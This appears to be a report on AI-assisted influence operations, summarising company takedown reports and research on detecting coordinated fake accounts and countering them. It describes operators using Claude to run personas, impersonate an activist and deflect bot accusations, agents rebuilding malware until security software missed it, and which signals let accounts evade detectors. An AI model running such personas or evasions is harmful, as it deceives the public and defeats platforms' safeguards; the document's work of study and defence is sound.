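The closest known case dates from early 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. The service used Claude to give each account a persona and to decide whether that persona should like, share, comment on or ignore real users' posts, depending on the client's political aims.

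Candid.Technology reported that the service kept records of each persona's traits and past engagement, and told the accounts to respond with humour or sarcasm if anyone accused them of being bots. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, though none of their posts went viral. An interaction could be as little as a like, so this figure does not measure how many people talked with a persona or even noticed one.

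This service had many personas, lasting identities and a shared objective, which are three of Schroeder and colleagues' five criteria for a swarm. It met the other two only in part, if at all. Claude reacted to individual posts, but Anthropic does not describe it changing tactics based on what had worked, or personas dividing tasks among themselves. People also chose the clients and their political aims.

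Six of the nine operations in Anthropic's 2026 report have had little or no mention so far. They divided the work between people and Claude as follows.

| Operation | What Claude did | What people did | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian state media | Turned news and social media posts into articles, captions and scripts | Chose the material and published it through outlets such as Sputnik and RT | Not rated |
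| Three Iranian state bodies | Wrote manuals, campaign plans and posts | Set the doctrine and spread the content | Three |
| Fake news for supporters of Bangladesh's Awami League party | Wrote headlines, stories and prompts for images | One person wrote the program and managed the accounts | Three |
| Iranian exile opposition | Wrote posts, profiled people in Iran and impersonated an activist | A committee approved content and managers reviewed it | Two |
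| Kenyan political posts | Turned talking points into batches of 50 posts | One person chose the topics and hashtags | One |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Wrote briefings, reports and testimony intended for the United Nations | Set the mission and funded about 300 fake influencer accounts | Three |

The Bangladeshi operation needed very little supervision. One program prompted Claude for 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts at a time, and another scheduled videos on YouTube a month ahead. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. Despite this automation, the operation does not appear to have been a swarm, because Anthropic describes no step in which the program learned from viewers' reactions.

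The Iranian exile operation, which Anthropic linked to the opposition group MEK, used AI more flexibly. Its members shared an agent whose long-term memory held instructions, approved sources and lists of banned words. The agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist to learn his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that AI was involved.

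The Category Two rating does not reflect how much those contacts trusted the person they thought they were talking to.

On Schroeder and colleagues' four-level scale, the radio scripts and the Kenyan posts are AI-assisted content production, while the French and Malaysian networks are coordinated synthetic personas. The 2025 service and the Iranian exile operation have some features of adaptive multi-agent campaigning, the lowest level that counts as a swarm. None of these operations let agents change the campaign's aims.

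People may stay involved partly because readers already trust them. Schroeder and colleagues note that a known person can share AI-written material as their own. Models also perform unevenly in African languages, so an operator using them may need local speakers to avoid obvious mistakes.

### Operations that nobody reports

In October 2026, Schroeder and colleagues found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms operating at scale, but this finding depends on what investigators can see. An AI company can find an operation only if the operator uses its models. The Chinese teams that ran DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines left no record of that work with OpenAI. OpenAI learned about them because one user also asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports, which a more careful team would not have done.

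Once an operation is under way, the AI company can no longer observe it and has to rely on platforms, journalists and other researchers. Olejnik and colleagues note that platforms restrict access to their data and that important signs may become clear only after a campaign has taken place. Accounts that vary their language and timing most successfully are the least likely to attract an investigation.

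The companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its 2026 report covers the "most notable and novel" cases it has found, not typical misuse. These cases are therefore probably more sophisticated than the average operation, and their number does not show how common such operations are. Their low Breakout ratings may also be misleading, because Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience.

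The companies' reports are not fully independent evidence. Anthropic found the Kenyan posts through a tip from OpenAI, and OpenAI began investigating the Godsin articles after a lead from Meta. Companies may also have a stake in the subject. One of the Chinese campaigns that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 had targeted OpenAI.

How much the lack of evidence matters depends on how likely investigators would be to find a swarm if one existed. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% estimate that autonomous swarms are operating at scale. If investigators would find clear evidence of such swarms half the time, finding none should lower the estimate to about 11%, because (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 0.11. If they would find it only one time in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 18%.

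Larger operations are probably more likely to be discovered. They need more accounts, computing and money, and often more staff, any of which can expose them. GoLaxy's documents leaked, and LKM put its 70 sites on shared hosting that led investigators to a single operator. Both operators made mistakes, so the cases can't be used to estimate how many others made none. But they suggest that many huge swarms are less likely to have gone unnoticed than a few dozen capable agents in one local forum.

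## Detecting coordinated accounts

Tips, leaks and operators' mistakes exposed many of the operations found in 2025 and 2026. Platforms and researchers also search for fake accounts systematically, by checking how a single account behaves, whether AI wrote its posts, whether several accounts behave too much alike, and technical records of how accounts were opened and run. Because genuine users usually far outnumber fake ones, even a small error rate in any of these methods can flag more genuine accounts than fake ones.

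### Classifiers of single accounts

Botometer is the best-known classifier of single accounts, and Shao and colleagues used it to identify likely bots on Twitter. It scores how automated an account looks based on its posting activity, the content of its tweets, and network features such as the ratio of followers to accounts followed.

*Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) describes an independent test of Botometer's second version. On most datasets, Botometer detected more than 90% of the bots on average, but its accuracy clearly varied by type of bot. It also misclassified many people as bots. According to *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022), Botometer at one point misclassified 47% of the members of the US Congress. That rate fell to 0.4% in May 2019, but in January 2021 it still misclassified the accounts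 of Reuters and Bernie Sanders.

Researchers also have to choose the score above which they call an account a bot. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of people who share false news, notes that published cut-offs range from 0.25 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. An account with a score of 0.5 would therefore count as a bot in one study and a person in another. The French researchers checked all 272 users in their sample who scored above 0.4 and kept them in the study because Botometer produces false positives.

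### Why most flagged accounts can be genuine

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1% are fake. A detector catches 95% of the fake accounts and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine ones.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fake | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Genuine | 990,000 | 19,800 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 29,300 |

Only about a third of the accounts the detector flags are fake, because there are 99 genuine accounts for every fake one. If half of all accounts were fake, 98% of the accounts it flagged would be fake.

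False flags also inflate counts of bots. A researcher who simply reported the share of flagged accounts would conclude that 2.9% of this platform's accounts were fake, almost three times the true figure. The correction is

true share = (flagged share − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate).

Botometer scored 6% of the accounts in Shao and colleagues' random sample as likely bots. If it caught 95% of bots and wrongly flagged 2% of people, the true share of bots would be about 4.3%. If it wrongly flagged 5% of people, the true share would be only 1.1%.

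Inflated bot counts can also make later detection less accurate. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* argues that studies using the tool, and media coverage of them, gave people unrealistic expectations of how common bots are. People with such expectations label too many accounts as bots, and a new classifier trained on their labels will have the same bias.

### Detectors of AI-written text

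A second group of detectors examines only the text. Some measure how predictable the words are to a language model, because models tend to choose likely words. Others are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI writing.

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, tested detectors of AI-written text on tweets about 11 controversial topics, such as abortion and Brexit. They generated 505,159 AI posts and compared them with tweets people had written before March 2022. A classifier trained on output from the models that generated the posts identified the AI text with up to 99% accuracy. Accuracy dropped significantly when the researchers first fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on real tweets. Detectors had particular trouble without access to the fine-tuned model, which platforms normally lack.

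Tweets from models without fine-tuning were easier to detect because they were longer than people's and used far more emojis. These differences almost disappeared after fine-tuning. Like the detectors, people struggled to identify text from a fine-tuned model. In a study with 250 participants, their accuracy was 54%, little better than guessing.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not be enough to identify fake accounts, because real people may use chatbots to translate or polish their posts, and the Internet Research Agency's staff wrote posts for fake accounts by hand.

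### Coordination networks

A coordination network is a graph that links accounts whose behaviour is more alike than independent users' would be. It can reveal a campaign whose accounts all look normal individually. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general method. A common version has five steps:

1. List what each account shared, such as links, hashtags or other people's posts, and leave out accounts that shared too little to compare.
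2. Give rare items more weight, because two accounts that share a viral video have less in common than two that share an obscure page. The usual formula, TF-IDF, multiplies the number of times an account shared an item by a weight that falls as more accounts share it.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of each pair of accounts. It is 0 if they shared nothing in common and 1 if their weighted items are in the same proportions.
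4. Keep only the links between accounts whose similarity is above a threshold.
5. Find clusters of accounts that the remaining links connect.

Suppose 1,000 accounts are discussing local politics. Of these, 500 have shared a newspaper article, ten have shared a recipe and four have shared a page attacking the mayor. One common weight for an item is ln(1 + *N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that shared the item. The article gets a weight of 1.10, the recipe 4.62 and the attack page 5.53. Three of the accounts shared these items the following number of times:

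| | Newspaper article | Recipe | Attack page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Account B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Account C | 4 | 1 | 0 |

After weighting, account A has 4.39 for the article and 11.05 for the attack page, while account B has 1.10 and 11.05. To get the cosine similarity, multiply the two accounts' values for each item and add up the results. Then divide by the product of the accounts' lengths, where a length is the square root of the sum of an account's squared values:

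(4.39 × 1.10 + 11.05 × 11.05) ÷ (11.89 × 11.11) ≈ 0.96

| Pair | Similarity without weights | Similarity with weights |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| A and C | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| B and C | 0.43 | 0.07 |

Without weights, A looks most like C because both often shared the popular article, but with weights it looks most like B. A threshold of 0.9 would keep only the link between A and B, so they would form a cluster. The two accounts may belong to one operator or to two residents who dislike the mayor, and an investigator would have to examine them to find out.

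Pacheco and colleagues applied the method to images about the Hong Kong protests, among other cases. They kept the strongest 1% of links and found three clusters, which together held 315 of the 2,945 accounts. One cluster supported the protests and two opposed them. In two of the three cases where they had bot scores, most of the coordinated accounts looked human, so a classifier that scores each account separately would probably have missed them.

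Researchers have since used similar networks on other platforms. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) adapted the method to video, and *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) used shared links to look for coordination before the 2024 US election.

### How well coordination networks work

Researchers often measure detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen fake account as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

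In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023), Luceri, Pantè and colleagues compared several methods on 49 million tweets that included operations from six countries or groups of countries. They used five signals: sharing the same posts, sharing the same links, sharing the same sequences of hashtags, quickly retweeting the same users, and posting similar text.

| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| One signal, with thresholds from earlier studies | 0.47–0.61 |
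| One signal, with thresholds tuned on labelled accounts | 0.52–0.72 |
| All five signals combined, ranking accounts by how central they are in the network | 0.84 |
| A classifier trained on labelled accounts' positions in the combined network | 0.95 |

The trained classifier did best, but it needs labelled accounts from known operations. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) found that its classifiers of coordinated activity did worse on campaigns that were not in their training data.

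A fixed similarity threshold can also mislead. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) compares two pairs of accounts in data from a Cuban operation, each with a similarity of about 0.74 in the hashtags they used. Chance would produce a similarity that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair. Accounts that post a lot use so many popular hashtags that they overlap even without coordination. The typical similarity expected by chance rises from about 0.2 for accounts with ten hashtag uses to above 0.9 for accounts with 500.

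Silva and colleagues compared each pair of accounts with 100,000 random draws that reflected how active the two accounts were and how popular each item was, then combined the results for retweets, hashtags and links. Their best version had an average AUC of about 0.75 across nine operations, but the AUC ranged from 1.0 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one. In the Iranian case, genuine accounts tended to look more suspicious than fake ones.

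These averages leave out accounts that shared too little to compare. Only about half of the roughly 9,800 fake accounts in the nine datasets had enough retweets, hashtags or links, and in one Iranian dataset only 227 of 2,519 did. An AI agent that mostly wrote its own replies to strangers might never appear in such a network.

### What language models change

Detectors are hard to test because researchers rarely have a complete list of a real campaign's members. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) therefore created their own campaigns. They collected messages from 195 Telegram channels covering the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran, then added AI-written channels to the dataset without posting anything on Telegram. These channels mixed ordinary posts with invented stories.

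| What the detector compares | AUC when the campaign's channels have it in common | AUC when they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 |
| Time of posting | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |
| Links | 1.00 | about 0.5 |

Language models make it easy to vary the text of posts, so an exact match is no longer a reliable sign of a campaign. Comparing meaning worked much better. The researchers used a model that turns each post into a list of numbers, which are similar for posts with similar meanings, even in different languages. This detector had an AUC of 1.00 for every campaign that posted its story often, including those with half their channels in Russian and half in English.

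The method was much less useful for quieter campaigns that spread vague rumours. The AUC was still 0.87 or 0.94, but on average no more than one of the ten channels ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. Most of the ten were genuine channels that relayed the same news sources.

Agents that share a goal can leave traces of coordination even when nobody scripts their posts. In Orlando and colleagues' simulations, campaign agents' posts were much more alike than those of ordinary agents. All the agents ran on the same model, so its writing style alone cannot explain the difference. The campaign agents also interacted heavily with one another, forming 74–89% of all possible links (one agent commenting on or re-sharing another's posts), depending on how much they knew about their teammates. However, nobody had asked these agents to hide their connections.

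Schroeder and colleagues expect operators to train swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of real movements. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites research showing that coordinated accounts already adjust their timing and language, and proposes treating changes in an account's behaviour as a signal in itself.

Detection may also become harder if ordinary users write with AI. Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated their test in a simulation where a language model also wrote for the genuine channels. The detector that compared meaning did little better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.6. By its measure, the simulated genuine channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as the real ones. The campaign's channels also published more ordinary posts in this version, which probably made them harder to find. The real internet is far from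 this extreme, but this result is a reason to distrust detectors tested only in simulations.

### Registration, hosting and device records

Even an operator whose language model writes well has to open accounts and connect to them from somewhere. A platform can look for accounts registered in quick succession, or accounts that use the same device or internet address. Investigators can also check whether websites share hosting, as LKM's fake news sites did.

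These clues have innocent explanations too. Students may share a school's computers, and thousands of people may join a platform on the day of a big news event. Outsiders can rarely measure how often such clues mislead, because the platforms hold most of the records.

Public account records can show when Twitter accounts have shared a handle, the name that begins with @. Users could change their handle, and someone else could then take the old one. Pacheco and colleagues searched 54 million records and found 7,879 accounts that had shared handles. In one cluster, six accounts shared seven handles, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and appeared to raise money from both sides. The researchers regard shared handles as suspicious in themselves, but did not report how many of the 7,879 accounts were deceptive.

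Account records are most useful in combination with other evidence. In the million-account example, the first detector flagged 9,500 fake accounts and 19,800 genuine ones. Suppose a check of device records also flags 80% of those fake accounts and 2% of the genuine ones. That leaves 7,600 fake and 396 genuine accounts, so 95% of the accounts flagged by both checks are fake. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but both could wrongly flag volunteers who post the same message from one campaign office.

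### People and AI against adaptive bots

*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could help detect bots that adapt to avoid detection. It used data from a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 80 bots, which promoted four positions, such as a 2% wealth tax. The program controlling the bots had learned by trial and error, with rewards for influence and penalties when an automated detector suspended a bot. Of the 225 people recruited, 86 took an active part. At the end of each day, they reported accounts they suspected of being bots, but they never learned whether they were right.

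| | Share of flagged accounts that were bots | Share of bots flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' reports, weighted by each person's accuracy | 67% | 51% |
| An existing AI detector, BotBuster | 56% | 60% |
| Several AI detectors combined, after training on accounts from the experiment | 83% | 68% |
| The same detectors combined with participants' reports | 87% | 68% |

The mixed team of people and trained detectors was the most precise, but adding people raised precision by only four points and did not catch more bots. Training the detectors on accounts from the same experiment helped much more. To train detectors this way, a platform facing a new campaign would first have to find some of its bots by other means.

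Participants' main weakness was that they never reported 228 of the 305 accounts on the network, including 38 bots. Of the accounts reported once, 47% were bots, compared with 63% of those reported twice. Participants did not improve over the five days.

The 87% figure would not hold on a real platform, because about half of the accounts in the comparison were bots. The results imply that the mixed team wrongly flagged roughly one in ten genuine accounts. On the platform with a million accounts and 1% fakes, it would flag about 6,750 fake accounts and more than 100,000 genuine ones, so only about 6% of its flags would be correct. The flags could still help moderators decide which accounts to examine first, but a platform could not safely delete accounts based on them alone.

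### A wargame with seven million bot posts

Building bots does not seem to make people more confident that they can spot bots. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes a four-week competition in which 108 teams of students from 18 Australian universities built AI bots to influence a fictional presidential election on a simulated social network. The voters were 4,000 characters, also run by language models, whose political views could change in response to what they read. The teams' bots wrote more than seven million posts, about 60% of everything on the platform.

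Vassar and colleagues report that 59% of respondents were unable to distinguish rival teams' bots from the background characters. That figure comes from 69 students' answers to a survey question about their confidence, not from a test. It combines the roughly 27% who said they had difficulty with the 32% who were neutral, while 40% thought they could tell the difference. Both kinds of account were AI, so the question was not about telling bots from people.

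Students were no more confident at detecting bots after the competition than before, but they reported less guilt and regret about spreading misinformation, perhaps because nothing they did had real consequences. The scoring rewarded likes and reposts, and some teams gave up subtle persuasion for mass posting. If real operators respond to platforms' incentives in the same way, many will run the high-volume campaigns that are easiest to detect.

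### False flags on real movements

Real movements coordinate too. Around the 2018 US midterm elections, Pacheco and colleagues looked for accounts that posted identical sequences of hashtags on the same day. The largest cluster on one day had 404 accounts, all of which had posted through Backfire Trump, an app that sent the president a tweet whenever someone died from gun violence. One of the smallest clusters was a pair of accounts promoting an animal welfare group's list of endorsed candidates.

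The method correctly identified these accounts as coordinated, but it cannot show whether they were deceiving anyone. Pacheco and colleagues therefore recommend that people inspect each cluster. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* also found that legitimate community activity made its classifiers less accurate.

Detection errors can affect some political groups more than others. Antonakaki and Ioannidis set their meaning-based detector to catch 80% of the channels in a quiet campaign, and it wrongly flagged 16.6% of the genuine ones. It flagged 27% of the genuine channels aligned with Iran, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones, and none of the Israeli ones. A detector that compared words had a different bias, flagging five of the eight Israeli channels during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. These groups are small, but the results suggest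 that a platform should check a detector's errors for each community before using it.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that channels influenced by a campaign are among the most likely to be mistaken for members of it. In each run of one simulated campaign, 15 genuine channels repeated the invented story in their own words, and the detector flagged 11 of them. The evidence is thin, because the detector also flagged about half of the channels that had not repeated the story. Still, deleting accounts for sharing a campaign's message risks removing genuine users who were deceived by it.

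### The loss of data access

Much of the evidence on accuracy comes from data that researchers can no longer easily collect. Twitter released more than 141 datasets on influence operations from 21 countries. Researchers could also use its academic search tool to find ordinary users who had discussed the same subjects at the same time. Luceri and colleagues needed both, because measuring a detector's false positives requires genuine accounts. Dawkins and colleagues relied on tweets that other researchers had collected before the platform, now X, put this kind of access behind a paywall.

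The operations in Luceri and colleagues' data ended by 2020, before language models could run convincing personas. An AUC of 0.95 on those accounts is therefore weak evidence of how well detectors would catch AI agents. The labels also come from Twitter's investigations, so the tests leave out any operation Twitter missed. If the missed operations were the best hidden, detectors may look better than they are.

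Other platforms do not fill the gap. Antonakaki and Ioannidis note that Telegram publishes no data on the accounts it removes, and Silva and colleagues write that data on past and current operations is extremely difficult to obtain because most platforms lack transparency. Without access to ordinary users' posts, a researcher who finds a suspicious cluster may be unable to tell whether its members are unusually alike or just interested in the same news.

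## What platforms and AI companies can still do

Some measures against fake accounts work only if the accounts look alike or write badly, and language models help operators avoid both. Measures that make it harder or more expensive to run many accounts or get their posts seen can still work when every account passes for a person, although they also burden genuine users.

### Takedowns and replacement accounts

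Platforms delete many fake accounts. Reddit removes about 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day on average, often before users see them, according to CyberInsider. But the number of accounts removed does not measure how much activity the removals prevented, because operators can open new accounts.

The effect of takedowns depends on how long accounts last compared with how long they take to replace. If a network needs three days to rebuild after each takedown, it is active 91% of the time when its accounts survive for 30 days, but only half the time when they survive for three. A language model can speed up rebuilding by writing new personas, but it cannot bring back the followers. A takedown therefore does little to a spammer but is a major setback for an operator who has spent a year winning a local group's trust.

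Operators who return with the same methods risk being caught the same way, but AI agents might change the methods automatically. In a hacking case that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, AI agents checked whether security software had detected the group's malware and rebuilt it until it escaped detection. An influence operator could similarly have agents change their methods when accounts are suspended. Progress would probably be slower, because a platform does not have to explain what gave an account away.

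### The price of a fake account

Most platforms ask new users to enter a code from a text message. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell these codes to people who want fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index that tracks the daily price of a code for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025:

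| Country | One verification | 1,000 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $4,930 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3,240 |
| United States | $0.26 | $260 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $100 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $80 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to SIM costs and photo ID rules. Verifying the 1,000 fake X accounts in the Malaysian operation would have cost about $100 at the global average price of $0.10 per X account.

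Platforms can make fake accounts more expensive without identifying them. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, codes from one large vendor worked 21% of the time and codes from another more than 90%. Much of the difference came from virtual phone numbers, which many platforms now block. If a buyer paid $0.26 for every attempt, a working account would cost $1.24 at the lower success rate and at most $0.29 at the higher one.

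The price of an account is an imperfect measure of a platform's defences because it also depends on demand. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram accounts and 15% for WhatsApp accounts. Both apps show users' phone numbers, so an operator needs local numbers. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily post about another. A platform that tightens its sign-up rules could compare the price of its accounts with prices on similar platforms over the same weeks, to separate the effect of the rules from a general rise in demand.

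### Posting limits, fees and checks on suspected bots

A limit on how often an account can post does less to restrain an operator when additional accounts are cheap. If each account may post 20 times a day, an operator who wants 10,000 daily posts needs 500 accounts, which would cost $50 to verify at the average price for X.

Limits on automated access have a similar weakness. A platform can restrict the interface through which programs post, but AI systems can increasingly browse websites like ordinary users and solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, *Personhood credentials*, 2024). Bots can also forward a CAPTCHA to a person who solves it for a fraction of a cent.

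Fees have more effect because they recur. At $5 a month per account, a network of 1,000 accounts would cost $60,000 a year. But the fee would keep out some poorer users, and Adler and colleagues think it would not stop the most profitable abuse.

Several platforms now ask suspicious accounts to show that a person is present. X sends them a "liveness check", which they can pass with a selfie video or Apple's Face ID or Touch ID (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). X also plans to let users wave a hand at the camera instead. Reddit accepts Face ID and passkeys, is considering other methods, and may restrict accounts that fail (Engadget, *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*).

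These checks depend on detection, because most users are never asked to complete one. According to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*, Reddit's rules do not prohibit using AI to write posts, and the site looks at signals such as how quickly an account writes. An agent that types at a human pace might avoid the check. Passing a check also does not show that a person has only one account, so one worker could pass 1,000 checks in about 17 hours if each took a minute.

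Meta may ask for a video selfie for a different purpose, to confirm that the person using an account is its owner. Users can let software compare the selfie with their profile photos. According to Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?*, the company deletes the face data after the comparison. This can help against stolen accounts, but confirming ownership doesn't reveal a fake account, because the person who created it is its owner.

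### How proof of personhood works

Proof of personhood limits how many accounts each person can have, however human the accounts look. The personhood credentials that Adler and colleagues propose would do this without revealing who the person is. Suppose Maria wants to join a town's online forum:

1. Maria applies to an issuer, such as a government office that gives one credential to each holder of a tax number. The issuer checks that she is a real person and that it has not given her a credential before. It relies on offline evidence, such as a passport, which an AI system cannot obtain by itself.
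2. Maria stores the credential on her phone.
3. The forum asks for proof of personhood. Her phone answers with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The forum learns only that the user holds a valid credential that has not yet opened an account there.
4. The forum gives Maria's account a pseudonym that applies only to that forum. Another site would get a different one. Even if the two sites and the issuer pooled their records, they could not use the credential to link her accounts.
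5. The credential expires after a time, or Maria has to confirm that she still controls it, which limits its value to a thief.

An operator can then verify at most

number of people × number of issuers × accounts allowed per credential.

On a platform that accepted credentials from three issuers and allowed one account per credential, the eighty or so staff on the Internet Research Agency's American project could have verified about 240 accounts. To verify 10,000, the agency would have needed credentials from more than 3,300 people. Suspensions would also be harder to evade, because the platform could refuse a new account to anyone whose credential it had banned.

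A single issuer would set the tightest limit on how many accounts an operator can open, but it would have great power over who can speak online. Adler and colleagues therefore favour several issuers, even though each additional one lets an operator open more accounts.

### What proof of personhood does not stop

An operator can buy, rent or steal other people's credentials. Adler and colleagues expect that if a service doesn't limit how often someone can use a credential, "authentication farms" will appear, where people verify accounts and then hand them to bots. Something similar already exists for other identity checks. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a Chinese-language site that advertises TikTok accounts as already verified under real names.

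If people rented out their credentials for $20 each, 1,000 accounts would cost $20,000, compared with about $100 for phone verification on X. That cost could put a small seller of fake comments out of business, but it would not stop a well-funded operator. One plan for a Russian-linked campaign in Africa had a budget of up to $600,000 a year.

A credential also does not show who writes an account's posts. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) describes accounts that people sometimes run themselves and sometimes leave to automated agents. The influencers Storm-1516 paid to spread its stories would pass any test of personhood.

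Some genuine users would fail verification. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. A hostile government could also deny credentials to its critics. If readers came to distrust unverified accounts, those critics would look like bots, much as politicians dismissed real opponents of data centres as Chinese fakes.

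The cryptography protects only the credential. Websites can still track people through their browsers, and a dishonest site could trick users into uploading a passport by claiming their credential needs renewal. Even a sound system might discourage dissidents who doubt that it would keep them anonymous.

The best-known existing system is World ID, from a project that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. Its spherical Orb photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they are a unique human before it issues an ID (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call*). World ID became generally available to Zoom's business customers in October 2026. World also aims to expand its use on the dating app Tinder and the document-signing service Docusign (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*).

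Those uses mostly concern whether one person is real. They do not test whether credentials reduce false majorities on a social network. A platform could test that by counting only verified accounts' likes in some communities and comparing those communities with similar ones where every like counts.

### Labels for automated accounts and account location

Reddit puts an "[App]" label on registered automated accounts, and since 31 March 2026 the label has also appeared on their profiles, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). This helps users recognise bots whose developers are honest about them, but an operator trying to fake a majority would not register.

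Labels may also have less effect than their designers hope. The openly automated account that Oda and colleagues ran on Reddit drew fewer replies than their human-looking one, but the Heidelberg students still conformed to bots that the instructions had identified as such.

The evidence on location labels is better. In November 2025, X began to show the country or region from which an account seems to operate. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) studied 8,200 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the United States. X's data placed half of them elsewhere. The study compared how each half's behaviour changed from the seven weeks before the launch to the 14 weeks after.

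| Outcome for accounts with a mismatched location | Change relative to the other accounts |
|---|---|
| Posts and replies | −13.1% |
| Posts and replies, accounts in Africa | −29.2% |
| Posts and replies, accounts in Asia | −24.4% |
| Posts and replies, accounts in Europe | no significant change |
| Reposts and replies received per original post | no significant change |
| Total reposts and replies received per week | −14.2% |

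The accounts lost engagement because they posted less. Readers reacted to each post as they had before, possibly because X shows an account's location on its profile page, where someone scrolling through posts will not see it.

The result is only partly about political influence. Some of the mismatched accounts probably belonged to Americans who had moved abroad. As a group, the mismatched accounts posted more about scams and cryptocurrency than the other accounts, but leaned no further left or right. The study also followed existing accounts, so it would miss an operator who abandoned them and opened new ones with a better disguise. Many of the vendors that University of Cambridge researchers studied sell ways around location labels.

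### Ranking and payments

An operator with thousands of accounts still needs people to see the accounts' posts, and fake engagement can make a post look popular to readers and ranking algorithms. In 2022, Anton Dek and co-authors found that about ten euros could buy about 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments.

Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms give less weight to synthetic engagement when they rank posts and share revenue. Suppose a post has 100 genuine likes and 900 fake ones. If the platform recognises 80% of the fake likes and wrongly discounts 2% of the genuine ones, it counts 278 likes instead of 1,000. The post looks much less popular, although 180 of the 278 likes are fake.

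This approach depends on detection, but its errors do less harm than mistaken takedowns. If the detector mistakes a genuine user for a bot, the user's likes lose their weight, but the user keeps their account. However, ordinary supporters who coordinate openly could lose reach without knowing why.

Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that platforms pay nothing for content that malicious swarms spread. That would hurt operators who use politics to attract attention for profit, but not governments, or companies paid directly by clients. Platforms may profit from fake accounts that inflate engagement figures, so the researchers recommend that platforms publish audited figures for bot traffic. The researchers don't estimate how much either measure would reduce manipulation.

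### Community Notes

Community Notes on X adds context to misleading posts instead of hiding them. Volunteers propose short notes, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar systems, and Meta has ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States.

The core of X's algorithm predicts each rating as

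*μ* + *iᵤ* + *iₙ* + *fᵤfₙ*,

where *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, *iᵤ* is the rater's generosity, *iₙ* is the note's helpfulness, and *fᵤ* and *fₙ* are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. If only left-leaning raters like a note, the last term accounts for their approval and *iₙ* stays low. X normally shows a note only if *iₙ* exceeds 0.40. A crowd of fake accounts with the same viewpoint therefore gains much less than it would from a simple vote.

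Reposts fell by 46% after X attached a Community Note to a post, according to a study by Slaughter and colleagues cited in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). But most proposed notes never appear. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that X had published 8.3% of them by January 2025, with an average delay of 26 hours. Meta had published about 6%. If 80% of a post's reposts would normally come before the note, a 46% cut in the rest would reduce the total by only about 9%.

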